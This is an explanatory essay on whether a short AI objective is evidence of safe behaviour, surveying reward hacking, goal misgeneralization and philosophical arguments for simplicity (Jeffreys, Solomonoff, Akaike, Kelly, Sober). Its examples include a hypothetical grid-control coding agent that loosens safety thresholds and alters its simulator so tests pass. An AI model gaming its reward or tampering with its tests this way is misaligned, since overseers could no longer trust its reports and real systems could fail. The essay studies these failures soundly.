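# Is the Simplicity of an AI's Objective Evidence That It Will Behave Safely?

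## What it means to call an AI's objective simple, and what would make that evidence

An AI system's objective is what its designers set it to achieve, such as winning for a chess program. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error. Its designers write a reward function, which gives each outcome a numerical score, and training adjusts the system to increase that score. Chatbot developers also train on people's ratings of answers and on written principles. An objective can fit on one line, run to many pages, or exist only as a second neural network that predicts which answers people will like.

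Researchers disagree about whether an AI's objective should be short. Some want a powerful system to follow a single clean principle, and distrust long mixtures of rules. Others suspect that a one-line objective leaves out something important. An objective's length may also have nothing to do with safety. Finding out requires being clear about what "simple" means, because people apply the word to several different things. They also often treat simplicity as evidence of safety without asking what would make it evidence.

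### The vocabulary, with a vacuum cleaner

Suppose a company builds a robot vacuum cleaner that learns its job. The designers want clean homes. What they actually want is the intended objective, whether or not anyone has written it down. Engineers cannot put "a clean home" directly into code, so they reward the robot whenever its camera sees a floor without dirt. This is the specified objective, which is what designers tell or train a system to achieve. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for the intended objective and may differ from it. A robot that pushes crumbs under the rug collects full reward in a dirty house. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the proxy while doing badly by the intended objective.

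Now suppose the engineers fix the reward so that it tracks dirt everywhere, including under rugs. They train the robot in show homes where dust gathers only along the walls, and it learns to follow walls. In the show homes, nobody could tell whether its goal was to follow walls or to remove dirt. In a real kitchen with flour in the middle of the floor, the robot circles the room expertly but never touches the flour. The goal it actually pursues, following walls, is its learned goal. This failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

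Both failures happen in real systems. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent missed it and ran to the end. The reward was correct, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. These problems also occur outside games. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), reward hacking in tests of AI systems is now a leading concern among the people who build the tests. In the experiments in *Reward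 Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models earned high visible reward but fell short on hidden safety objectives, without any training on the task.

So there are two gaps, one between what designers want and what they specify, and another between what they specify and what the system learns. A system can have both. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes them as "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation", but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking. The distinction matters for simplicity because a well-chosen short objective could close the first gap without closing the second.

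Saying that a system has a "goal" need not imply that it has desires. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally.

### Four things people call simple

"Simple" can describe the written objective, the agent's design, the learned goal, or somebody's theory of the system, and one of these can be simple when another is not. A large language model's objective in its first phase of training is just to predict the next piece of text, and the training program is fairly short too. But the result is a network of billions of numbers, and nobody can read off what goals it has learned, if any. "It predicts text" is a short theory of that network, but a poor guide to whether it will give someone dangerous advice. Even when the written objective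 and the learned goal are about equally simple, they can differ, as they did for the CoinRun agent, whose written objective was "get the coin" and whose learned goal was "go to the end".

A complicated objective can also come with a clear theory. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi builds an agent with five objectives ranked in strict priority, including deference, truthfulness and keeping its off switch available. "Corrigible" means disposed to accept correction and shutdown by overseers. Nayebi proves theorems about how the agent behaves when a person may want to switch it off.

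The most common measure of simplicity is description length, the length of the shortest statement of something in a given language. That length depends on the language. "Keep the house clean" is four words in English but would be a very long program. Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, describes corrigibility as "a single, intuitive property" that people can grasp without much trouble, and proposes a mathematical measure of it. A later note on the same page reads: "My attempted formalism failed catastrophically." The idea may still be simple in English, but nobody has shown that it is simple in mathematics.

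Philosophers also divide simplicity into elegance, which is having few and concise principles, and parsimony, which is positing few kinds of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry observes that gaining one typically means losing some of the other. By positing a then-unseen planet, Neptune, astronomers added an object to the solar system but avoided complicating the laws of motion. An AI's objective can likewise be simple in one sense and not the other. A reward that counts only profit, but needs forty pages of accounting rules to define profit, is parsimonious but not elegant.

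Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions three ways a proxy can simplify what people want. It can drop some of the features they care about, as when someone judges health by step count. It can keep all the features but combine them crudely, say by giving each the same weight because the right weights are unknown. Or it can track something else that tends to go along with what people value. All three are simpler to use than the original, and there is no reason to expect them to fail in the same circumstances.

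*Simplicity arguments for scheming* warns against equating "simpler" with "more probable to begin with". Under that definition, "the murderer is a man" would be a simple hypothesis in a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, just because it starts out probable. Similarly, defining a "simple objective" as one that is probably safe would make simplicity a sign of safety by definition, but we would have learned nothing about AI.

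### Safe behaviour and predictable behaviour

"Behaves safely" here means that a system does no serious harm by pursuing the wrong thing, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Harm that a user deliberately directs doesn't count against the system, and neither does harmless incompetence. The definition has to include new situations because a system can pursue the wrong thing and still have a perfect record in familiar ones, as the wall-following vacuum cleaner did in the show homes.

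Safety in this sense is different from predictability. Shah and colleagues studied an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited them in a wrong order. The agent followed that instead, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. An observer who knew that the agent had learned to follow its partner could have predicted this bad route in advance. Acting at random, or doing nothing, would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost far less reward than it had by competently pursuing the wrong goal.

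*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar point about much stronger systems. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to increase that reward. Simple *behaviour* is safe in the paper's model, but a simple *objective* could still be dangerous.

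Predictability is still useful because someone who can foresee the harm can decline to switch the system on. But that protection comes from the person who checks for the harm and acts on what they find.

### When simplicity would be evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds.

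Suppose there are 100 safe AI designs and 100 unsafe ones. If 30 designs in each group are simple, the ratio of the share of safe designs that are simple to the share of unsafe designs that are simple is 1. Learning that a randomly drawn design is simple then leaves its chance of being safe at 50%. If 60 of the safe designs and 30 of the unsafe ones are simple, the ratio is 2, so learning that a design is simple raises the odds that it is safe from 1:1 to 2:1, or from a 50% chance to 67%. If those two figures were reversed, simplicity would be equally strong evidence that a design is unsafe.

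Evidence that doubles the odds that a design is safe can still leave it probably unsafe. If only one design in ten is safe, the odds start at 1:9, and doubling them gives 2:9, or about an 18% chance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that arguments from simplicity in general can make a hypothesis more plausible without making it plausible outright.

Both figures matter, but people debating AI tend to give only one. The racing boat and the CoinRun agent had short objectives and went wrong. But researchers give short objectives to most game-playing agents, including the ones that work as intended, so a list of failures with short objectives is weak evidence by itself. Nobody has the full tally, and the numbers above are invented, so anyone making an argument about simplicity needs some other reason to think the two figures differ.

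People usually add "other things being equal", and the phrase changes the question. It asks whether simple designs are safer among designs that are alike in every other relevant way. Here is how the invented 60 and 30 might break down once capability comes in:

| | Safe designs | Simple ones among them | Unsafe designs | Simple ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak systems | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
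| Capable systems | 20 | 4 | 80 | 16 |
| All systems | 100 | 60 | 100 | 30 |

Over all systems, simplicity doubles the odds of safety. But among weak systems, 70% of both the safe and the unsafe designs are simple, and among capable systems, both figures are 20%. Simplicity looks informative overall only because weak systems tend to be both simple and harmless. Someone who knows only the length of a system's objective could reasonably use the overall likelihood ratio of 2, but an engineer choosing between two objectives for the same powerful system should use a ratio of 1.

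The engineer's comparison is hard to set up in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the biologist Kent Holsinger's remark that competing hypotheses seldom explain the facts equally well, so a rule for breaking ties is seldom needed. Ties between objectives are probably rarer still, because a shorter objective usually omits something and so differs in content as well as length. According to the same entry, the philosopher Elliott Sober holds that simplicity's value as evidence depends on background facts about the particular subject. If he is right, simplicity's good record in physics would not carry over to reward functions without further argument.

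### The two attitudes, and two kinds of reason

The first reason to favour a short objective is that people can read all of it, look for loopholes, and sometimes prove things about a system that follows it. Harms adds that because corrigibility is simple, existing training methods should get AI systems to imitate it fairly well, at least in familiar settings. Harms would make it the sole target, in place of the usual mixture of goals such as helpfulness and honesty. But much of the case depends on what corrigibility is, rather than on its simplicity. An almost corrigible system might help its makers correct it, which one would not expect of a system devoted to another equally short goal. Proofs are also possible for objectives with several parts, as Nayebi's five-part agent shows.

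On the unfavourable view, a short objective leaves out things that matter, and a capable system will sacrifice them. *Why Agent Foundations?* tells of a Soviet nail factory whose planners first rewarded the number of nails and got tiny, useless ones, then rewarded total weight and got lumps of steel. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Wang and colleagues describe proxies as lossy compression of what people want. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score, and strong training then pushes a system towards whichever is easier to produce.

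Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Engineers could patch that flaw once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible flaws to list in advance, and that a safe objective that judges only outcomes would have to carry a prohibitive amount of information about its designers' preferences. Their argument depends on assumptions about how little one can infer about the value of other outcomes from the value of one. It also proves less against *short* objectives than it first appears to, because they apply it to any objective that today's industrial methods produce, including long ones. If short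 and long objectives both fail, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. They measure how much information an objective contains about what people want, and a long objective full of irrelevant detail has no more of that than a short one.

Proxies do not always fail. Neth points out that they let people make decisions when the real values are too complicated to measure, and gives cases where maximizing a proxy leaves everyone better off than before.

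Philosophers distinguish epistemic reasons to prefer a simple theory, which make it more likely to be true, from methodological ones, which make it better to work with. An epistemic reason to prefer simple objectives would be that they are more likely to be safe. The argument that they are easier to check is methodological. Ease of checking can lead to evidence of safety, but only if someone actually checks. Suppose half of all objectives are flawed, whatever their length, and inspectors pass every sound objective but catch 80% of the flawed short ones and only 20% of the flawed long ones. The odds that an objective is sound are then 5:1 for a short one that passes, 5:4 for a long one that passes, and still 1:1 for a short one that nobody has inspected.

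## Arguments that simpler theories are more likely to be true or to predict well

For a long time scientists justified their preference for simple theories by saying that God had made a simple world. Newton wrote that "Nature is pleased with simplicity," and Leibniz held that God had chosen the world with the simplest hypotheses and the richest phenomena. Few philosophers would now base the preference on theology, and Sober, in *Parsimony*, describes the gap this left in the foundations of scientific inference. The preference survived, usually under the name of Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Most attempts to justify it without God use probability. Their proponents disagree about whether simplicity helps people find the truth or only helps them predict.

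A simpler theory is sometimes at least as probable as a more complex one just because it claims less. Suppose one doctor says that a virus helped cause an outbreak, and another says that a virus and contaminated water both did. The first claim is true whenever the second is, so it can't be less probable. But this holds only because the first doctor said nothing about the water. If the first doctor adds that the water played no part, the two claims contradict each other, and no theorem of probability makes the one with fewer causes more probable. Sober compares saying nothing about the water to agnosticism, and denying its role to atheism. Scientific theories usually contradict each other, so a preference for the simpler one needs a better argument than this.

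### Giving simple laws a head start

In 1921 Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed that simpler laws have a higher prior probability, meaning the probability they have before anyone looks at the data. Jeffreys later gave a rule for calculating it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The law is written as a differential equation, and *k* is the sum of its order (how many times it differentiates), its degree (the power to which it raises the highest derivative) and the absolute values of its coefficients. The law's prior probability is 2 to the power of minus *k*. A law with a *k* of 4 has a prior probability of 1/16 and a law with a *k* of 10 has one of 1/1,024, so the data would have to be 64 times more probable under the more complicated law to make the two laws equally probable.

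There is a mathematical reason to want something like this. If infinitely many laws all had the same positive probability, the total would exceed 1. So if only finitely many laws share any given *k*, their probabilities must eventually shrink as *k* grows. But someone could still give the highest probabilities to laws with a *k* of about a million and have the probabilities fall only after that.

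Karl Popper noticed a worse problem, that Jeffreys's approach contradicts the axioms of probability. A straight line has the equation *y* = *a* + *bx*, and a parabola has the equation *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², so every line is a parabola with *c* = 0. If the true law is a line, it also belongs to the family of parabolas. The family of lines therefore can't be more probable than the family of parabolas, just as a playing card can't be more likely to be a heart than to be red. Yet Jeffreys's approach gives the family of lines the higher probability.

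Popper concluded that simpler theories are *less* probable, and that scientists should prefer them because they are easier to refute. For example, three data points can rule out every straight line, but ruling out every parabola takes at least four. Sober grants that being easier to refute is convenient, but objects that it gives no reason to trust the simpler theory's predictions. It also doesn't distinguish one particular line from one particular parabola, since one data point off the curve refutes either.

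In 1988, Colin Howson proposed stipulating that *c* is not 0 in a parabola, so that the families of lines and parabolas no longer overlap. One can then consistently give the lines a higher probability. But Sober points out that scientists often compare families that overlap, and Howson's proposal doesn't help with those comparisons. It also doesn't explain why anyone should think *c* is more likely to be exactly 0 than to be any of the infinitely many other numbers. Few people would bet that a pin dropped somewhere along a mile-long line will land exactly at the start.

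Experience sometimes gives us a good reason to assume that an effect is zero. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, consider a new, untested drug. If most new drugs turn out to do nothing, it makes sense to start by assuming that this one has no effect. They add that it would make less sense to assume that aspirin has no side effects, given what doctors know about how it acts on the body. The reason to start from zero therefore comes from experience with drugs, since a general rule about equations would treat both cases alike.

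Without such experience, the argument looks circular. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, observe that a prior bias towards complexity would yield the opposite verdict, so the argument favours simplicity only because its users assume a bias towards it. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, goes further and denies that more parsimonious theories are more probable, other things being equal. Some philosophers accept the circularity. Richard Swinburne holds that simplicity is evidence of truth as a basic principle of reasoning, with no deeper justification.

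The best case for Swinburne's position may be a humorous example in Velasco's *Ockham's Razors*, a review of Sober's 2015 book of that title. Velasco imagines creatures called "can't see ums", which are afraid of humans and very good at hiding, so nobody would expect to find evidence of them even if they existed. Velasco thinks it reasonable to believe that they don't exist, rather than to suspend judgment, and suspects that any explanation of their low prior probability will turn out to be a version of Ockham's razor. That seems right for invented creatures, but it is much less clear that the same instinct is a reliable guide to whether a relationship is linear or parabolic.

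### Counting the length of a description

Jeffreys's *k* applies only to equations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to anything a computer can describe. His method uses a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and treats each program as a hypothesis about where a string of data came from. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus *n*, the probability that *n* tosses of a fair coin would produce it. No program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. To predict the next bit, the method discards every program that gets the past data wrong, then compares the total weight of the programs that print a 0 next with that of the programs that print a 1.

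Suppose the data so far are 01 repeated forty times. A program that prints 01 forever might take 20 bits. A program that prints 01 forty times and then switches to zeros must also encode the number forty and an extra instruction, so it might take 30 bits. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight, so the prediction is that the pattern will continue.

Solomonoff also proved that if the data come from a random process that some program can simulate, this method's total expected error is limited, however long it runs. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability the method gives to the next bit being a 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of these errors is at most about 0.35 times the length, in bits, of the shortest program for the process.

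A similar guarantee holds for any prior that gives the true process some positive weight, and the guarantee is stronger the larger that weight is. Someone who gave a complicated process more weight than Solomonoff's method does would learn faster if that process were the true one. The theorem is often taken to vindicate simplicity, but it shows only that people learn quickly if they gave the true process substantial weight at the outset. The method also cannot be carried out exactly, because no program can compute all the weights.

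The deeper difficulty is that a hypothesis's length depends on the language used to state it. Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the word "grue", which describes anything that is green and first observed before some future time *t*, or blue and first observed at *t* or later. Every emerald that anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", since "grue" takes a whole clause to define. But people who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the colours, would need a clause to define "green" as grue if first observed before *t* and bleen if first observed at *t* or later. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, points out that uniformity depends on the language too. In the vocabulary of these grue speakers, if all emeralds are green, some are grue and others are bleen.

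Solomonoff's choice of universal computer raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a partial reply. Any universal computer can run a translator for programs written for any other, so switching computers changes the length of a description by at most the length of the translator. Because that length is fixed, the choice of computer matters less as the data grow.

But people have to choose theories using finite data. Suppose the translator takes 100 bits. On one computer, theory A takes 50 bits and theory B takes 80, so A starts out about a billion times more probable. On the other computer, A could take as many as 150 bits while B still takes 80, which would make B start out 2^70 times more probable. Both computers are universal, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. A computer with "grue" built in is contrived, but people's sense of which vocabulary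 is natural presumably depends a lot on what they have already learned about the world.

### Why a good fit impresses less in a flexible theory

Another approach uses no priors and compares theories only by the ratio of their likelihoods. A theory's likelihood is the probability it gives to the data. Under the law of likelihood, evidence favours the theory with the higher likelihood.

Suppose Anna says a parcel will come on Tuesday or Wednesday, with equal probability, and Ben says it will come on one of the next twenty days, all equally likely. It comes on Tuesday. Anna gave that outcome a probability of 1/2 and Ben gave it 1/20, so the evidence favours Anna's theory by a factor of ten. A delivery a week later would have refuted Anna's theory but not Ben's. The probabilities a theory assigns to the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so a theory that allows for many outcomes can't give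 a high probability to each. A rigid theory that gets the data right therefore receives more support than a flexible one that also allows for them, and this holds without assuming that the world is simple.

The likelihood argument favours rigid theories, but a rigid theory need not be simple. Dubova and colleagues distinguish "parsimony by constraints", which is inflexibility, from "parsimony by components", which is having few causes, mechanisms or variables. Theories with fewer components are often less flexible, because each adjustable part lets a theory fit more patterns. But quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged particles, has many theoretical components and still makes extremely precise predictions, so the likelihood argument counts in its favour.

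Francis Crick's argument about the origin of life is a strong example of the approach. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, the table that matches triplets of DNA letters with amino acids. Sober compares the hypothesis that all current life descends from one ancestor with the hypothesis that it descends from 27 separate beginnings. The first is simpler, and it also makes the shared code far more probable. Many other codes would have worked just as well, so separate beginnings would probably have produced different ones. Changing the code usually harms an organism that already depends on it, so descendants keep the one they inherit. Crick called the code a "frozen accident". If chemistry had allowed only one workable code, all 27 beginnings would have produced it, and the shared code would not have been evidence for the simpler hypothesis.

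A common complaint is that absurd theories can have high likelihoods. The hypothesis that gremlins are bowling in the attic makes noises overhead very probable, but nobody should believe it. Sober (2012) accepts this in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, a reply to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. He says that the law of likelihood describes only what the evidence at hand favours, not what to accept or what is most plausible overall. That is a fair defence, but it means that someone who wants to know whether a simple theory is *probably* true still needs a prior.

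Working out how probable a flexible theory makes the data can also be hard. It was easy for Ben, who said that all twenty days were equally likely. But "the relationship is some straight line" covers infinitely many lines. Its likelihood is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable each line is if the theory is true, and the theory doesn't specify those probabilities.

### Overfitting, and how much to charge for a parameter

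Sober explains curve-fitting with the example of someone who heats a sealed pot of gas and records its temperature and pressure. Neither gauge is perfect, so the points scatter a little around the true relationship. A sufficiently bumpy curve will pass through every point, but it will fit the gauges' errors as well as the behaviour of the gas, which statisticians call overfitting. The errors will be different next time, so the curve will predict new readings badly. A smoother curve that misses most of the points slightly will often predict better.

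In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to discount a good fit for the number of adjustable parameters used to get it. For each family of curves, his method finds the curve that makes the data most probable, takes the logarithm of that probability, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If the size of the measurement errors is treated as known, a line has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a cubic has four. The method selects the family with the highest score. Akaike proved that, under certain assumptions, the score is an unbiased estimate of how well the fitted curve will predict new data, on average over many sets of data.

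Gideon Schwarz proposed a different discount in 1978, the Bayesian information criterion. For each parameter, it subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of data points instead of 1. Schwarz was estimating the average likelihood of the whole family, which is hard to calculate for "some straight line or other". He simplified the problem by assuming that all parameter values are equally probable to begin with.

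Here are both criteria applied to some invented results:

| Family | Log-likelihood of best curve | Parameters | Akaike score | Bayesian score, 20 readings | Bayesian score, 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | -60 | 2 | -62 | -63.0 | -66.9 |
| Cubic, slightly better fit | -59 | 4 | -63 | -65.0 | -72.8 |
| Cubic, much better fit | -55 | 4 | -59 | -61.0 | -68.8 |

A cubic always fits at least as well as a line, because a line is a cubic with two of its parameters set to 0. In the second row, the cubic's fit is better by 1, so it makes the data about 2.7 times more probable. But its two extra parameters add 2 to its penalty, so the line scores higher, -62 to -63. If the cubic's fit were -55 instead, it would be better than the line's by 5 with the same added penalty, and the cubic would score higher, -59 to -62. With 20 readings, the Bayesian criterion also favors the cubic in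 this case. With more than about 148 readings, its penalty for the two extra parameters exceeds 5, so it favors the line.

Unlike most defences of simplicity, these criteria specify exactly how much fit a gain in simplicity is worth, but they specify different amounts. Sober and Malcolm Forster, who brought Akaike's work to philosophers' attention, see no real conflict, since the criteria estimate different quantities. In simulations, Forster found that each predicts better than the other in some circumstances, but scientists often don't know which circumstances they are in.

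Akaike's score estimates how well a theory will predict. A false theory can predict better than a true one, so the score doesn't support the claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. Suppose the gas follows a cubic with a very slight bend, and someone has only ten rough readings. With four adjustable parameters, the cubic can easily fit the errors in those readings, so a straight line may well predict better, even if everybody knows it is wrong. Sober reports that models known to be false often score higher than models known to be true, and takes this as a reason to consider instrumentalism, the view that science aims at useful predictions.

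Akaike assumed that the new data come from the same source as the old, over the same range, so a curve fitted to readings between 20 and 80 degrees isn't guaranteed to predict well at 300. A model that predicts well in undisturbed conditions may also fail once somebody intervenes. In Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's example, one can predict cancer rates accurately from the number of ashtrays in people's homes, but it would be a mistake to expect a ban on ashtrays to reduce cancer.

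Recent work has also shown that counting parameters is not a safe way to tell which model will overfit. Dubova and colleagues describe "double descent", in which a model's prediction error can rise and then fall again as parameters are added. In their illustration, the true curve is a cubic, and a polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as one of degree 3. The fitting procedure seems to favour smooth curves, although nobody built in that preference. A defender of simplicity can say that the chosen curve is simple in some other sense, and researchers are looking for measures that would support this. It is still unclear how well such models predict in entirely new settings.

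McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, asks how far the argument extends beyond science. Simple models do well in science because the data are noisy, and complex models fit the noise. But when philosophers' intuitions mislead them, McIntyre argues, the cause is typically systematic bias, which parsimony does nothing to correct. If the pot's gauge reads a little high one time and a little low the next, a smooth curve averages out the errors, but if the gauge always reads three degrees too high, the curve will be three degrees too high as well. Philosophers who cite the success of simple models in science are therefore relying on a justification that doesn't apply to their own problem. Anyone who appeals to simplicity faces the same question of whether the errors are random or all in the same direction.

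Gordon Belot's criticism applies even where the data are noisy. *Sober as a Judge* (Belot 2016) compares Akaike's criterion with cross-validation, which leaves out one data point, fits each model to the rest, and checks how well the model predicts the missing point. It repeats this for every point and chooses the model with the smallest total error, without ever counting parameters. Yet for a wide class of problems, the two methods always choose the same model once there are enough data. Sober argued that parsimony is relevant to prediction because Akaike's criterion works well in the long run and takes the number of parameters into account. The same reasoning would show that parsimony is irrelevant, because cross-validation also works well in the long run and ignores the number of parameters.

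Belot gives a simpler version with a coin. One way to estimate how often it lands heads is to use the proportion of heads so far. Another is to ignore every prime-numbered toss and use the proportion of heads among the rest. Both methods are virtually certain to reach the right answer eventually. It would be silly to conclude that the order of the tosses matters just because the second method uses it.

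Sober already concedes in his book that Akaike's result "by itself, does not suffice to justify your using" the criterion, but he leaves open whether further theorems might justify it. Belot replies that the verdict on parsimony should then be "not proven". He doubts that such theorems will be found, since on one standard measure of efficiency the two methods are again equally good across many problems.

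Another reply is that cross-validation penalises needless flexibility without an explicit penalty for it, because a model that fits the errors in its data will predict the held-out points poorly. Dubova and colleagues make a similar point, calling the importance of parsimony in such methods "an automatic by-product" of aiming at accuracy. But if a researcher can test a model's predictions directly, the parameter count adds little information.

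### Changing one's mind as seldom as possible

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends simplicity without claiming that simple theories are more probable or predict better. He considers a scientist who wants a method that is sure to reach the truth eventually, with as few retractions (abandoned theories) as possible on the way.

Fitzpatrick explains the idea with emeralds. Suppose that either all emeralds are green, or they are all grue for some switching date. One scientist says "green" until a blue emerald turns up, then says "grue" with that date, and so retracts at most once. Another begins with "grue, switching in 2050". If emeralds are still green after 2050, this scientist must eventually move to "green" to reach the truth if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald may then turn up and force a second retraction. Kelly measures a theory's complexity by the retractions that the structure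 of the question can force, so rewriting everything in "grue" and "bleen" doesn't change the measure.

The general argument works in the same way. Suppose a scientist is trying to find out which kind of polynomial describes some data, and an opponent chooses the data. The opponent can supply data that look like a line until the scientist says "line", then add a slight bend until the scientist says "parabola", then add another until the scientist says "cubic". Any method that is sure to reach the truth can be forced into those two retractions. But a scientist who says "cubic" while the data still look straight can be forced into three, first back to the line, then to the parabola, and then to the cubic again. For questions that meet certain structural conditions, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove that among logically consistent methods that converge to the truth, the efficient ones are exactly those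 that never choose a theory unless it is the uniquely simplest one compatible with the data, and never drop it while it remains so. They also prove that scientists can't improve on this by choosing theories at random.

The guarantee concerns the worst case for each level of complexity. A scientist who guesses "cubic" at the start may be lucky and never retract, and Kelly doesn't claim that starting simple reduces retractions on average. The argument therefore gives no likelihood ratio. It supports starting with the simplest theory even if the truth is just as likely to be complicated.

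Fitzpatrick thinks Kelly's argument is too weak. Standard aerodynamics and a grue-like rival, on which aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow, both fit every flight so far. Kelly can say that believing the standard theory avoids a needless reversal on the way to the truth. But that is a claim about the long run, and it gives tomorrow's passengers no reason to expect that the standard theory will do better tomorrow than any other theory that fits the data.

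Kelly could reply that nobody has ever justified confidence about what we haven't observed, so efficiency is the best anyone can hope for. Fitzpatrick agrees that the problem of induction is unsolved, but thinks a justification of scientific methods must cover prediction because prediction is so central to science. Kelly could also let scientists hold degrees of belief, provided they update them in a way that reaches the truth efficiently. Fitzpatrick answers that those degrees of belief would still serve the long-run goal and would give no assurance about what will happen tomorrow. This objection seems decisive against using Kelly's theorem as a reason for confidence, but it doesn't undermine the theorem as advice on the order in which to try theories.

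*Occam's Razor* (2016), a notebook page by a friend of Kelly's, is more favourable to his argument, calling it nearly the only justification of the razor that doesn't beg the question, change the subject or make massive assumptions about nature. But it says the definitions of "complexity" and "faster" that make the proofs work are not entirely compelling. Sober rejects Kelly's approach, partly because it requires scientists to accept or reject theories outright. In *Ockham's Razors* (2016), another review of Sober's book, Steel argues that this objection is unfair because Sober's preferred methods also end by favouring one theory over another.

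### Sober's local view

Sober once thought that simplicity was the same virtue in every science. By 1988 Sober had given up that view, and in 1990 suggested that philosophers might do without Ockham's razor altogether. Sober took a milder position in the 2015 book, arguing that parsimony matters when it serves a more basic goal, such as finding the theory with the higher likelihood or the better predictions, and that whether it does so depends on facts about the subject. Sober maintains this position in a 2026 article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, arguing that when it is plausible to infer a common cause, the inference usually rests on empirical assumptions.

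In most of the arguments above, simplicity alone doesn't explain why the simpler theory deserves support; the explanation also requires a fact about the subject. Crick's argument relied on the genetic code being a frozen accident. Assuming that a drug does nothing makes sense if most drugs do nothing. Akaike's criterion depends on the data being noisy and on new data coming from the same source as the old.

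It can also be unclear which theory is simpler. Chimpanzees avoid reaching for food where a human competitor would see them. Some psychologists say chimpanzees understand what the human can see (the "mind-reading" theory), while others say they have only learned how humans behave. The second theory doesn't assume this mental ability, but its critics say it needs a separate explanation for each experiment, whereas an understanding of seeing would explain them all. Sober counts adjustable parameters and judges the mind-reading theory less parsimonious but more unifying. Velasco thinks the mind-reading theory could just as well be called simpler. No general principle of simplicity will settle a dispute like this, and Sober proposes a new experiment instead.

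Velasco doubts, however, that background facts can explain every good use of the razor. When biologists found that they could explain life without vital forces, they concluded that there were none, and nobody argued for remaining agnostic. Velasco thinks the biologists were right, but can't find a likelihood or a gain in predictive accuracy that would justify their conclusion. Perhaps it is simply reasonable to reject things that we don't need in our explanations.

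Sober could answer that experience supports this too, since so many idle entities have turned out not to exist. That works for entities whose existence implied predictions that failed. But if nobody could ever have detected an entity, we can conclude that it doesn't exist only by applying the razor, so such cases can't independently support the razor. Velasco may therefore be right about this one use, but it covers only the removal of parts that do nothing. When the extra part of a theory does make a difference, as the extra term in a cubic does, a preference for leaving it out needs a reason specific to the subject. In curve-fitting the reason is random error, and in genetics it is the frozen accident. Anyone who takes simplicity as evidence about something else, such as an AI's objective, has to find a fact about that subject that justifies the preference.

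## Whether those arguments apply to an objective

An argument that simple theories are more likely to be true doesn't directly apply to a hand-written objective, because an objective such as "reduce power cuts" is neither true nor false. A scientific theory is supposed to match the world, whereas a system with an objective is supposed to make the world match the objective. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a 15-degree room isn't wrong about the temperature, as a thermometer reading 20 would be. The setting is the temperature the heating is supposed to reach.

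Only a claim *about* the objective, such as "a system that pursues this will do what its designers want", can be true or false. The philosophers' arguments might support such a claim, but each would need an extra assumption.

Jeffreys and Solomonoff gave shorter hypotheses a higher prior probability. To apply this to objectives, one would have to assume that what designers want is likely to have a short description. Even that assumption would give a short objective little support, because a short hypothesis can still have a very low prior probability. Scientists need data to raise that probability, and someone writing an objective may have none.

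The likelihood argument favours theories that rule out a lot. A theory usually rules out more when it has fewer adjustable parts, but an instruction rules out less when it has fewer clauses. Shortening "fetch my coat without waking the baby" to "fetch my coat", for example, removes the ban on waking the baby. A short instruction therefore resembles a theory with more adjustable parts, which deserves less credit under this argument.

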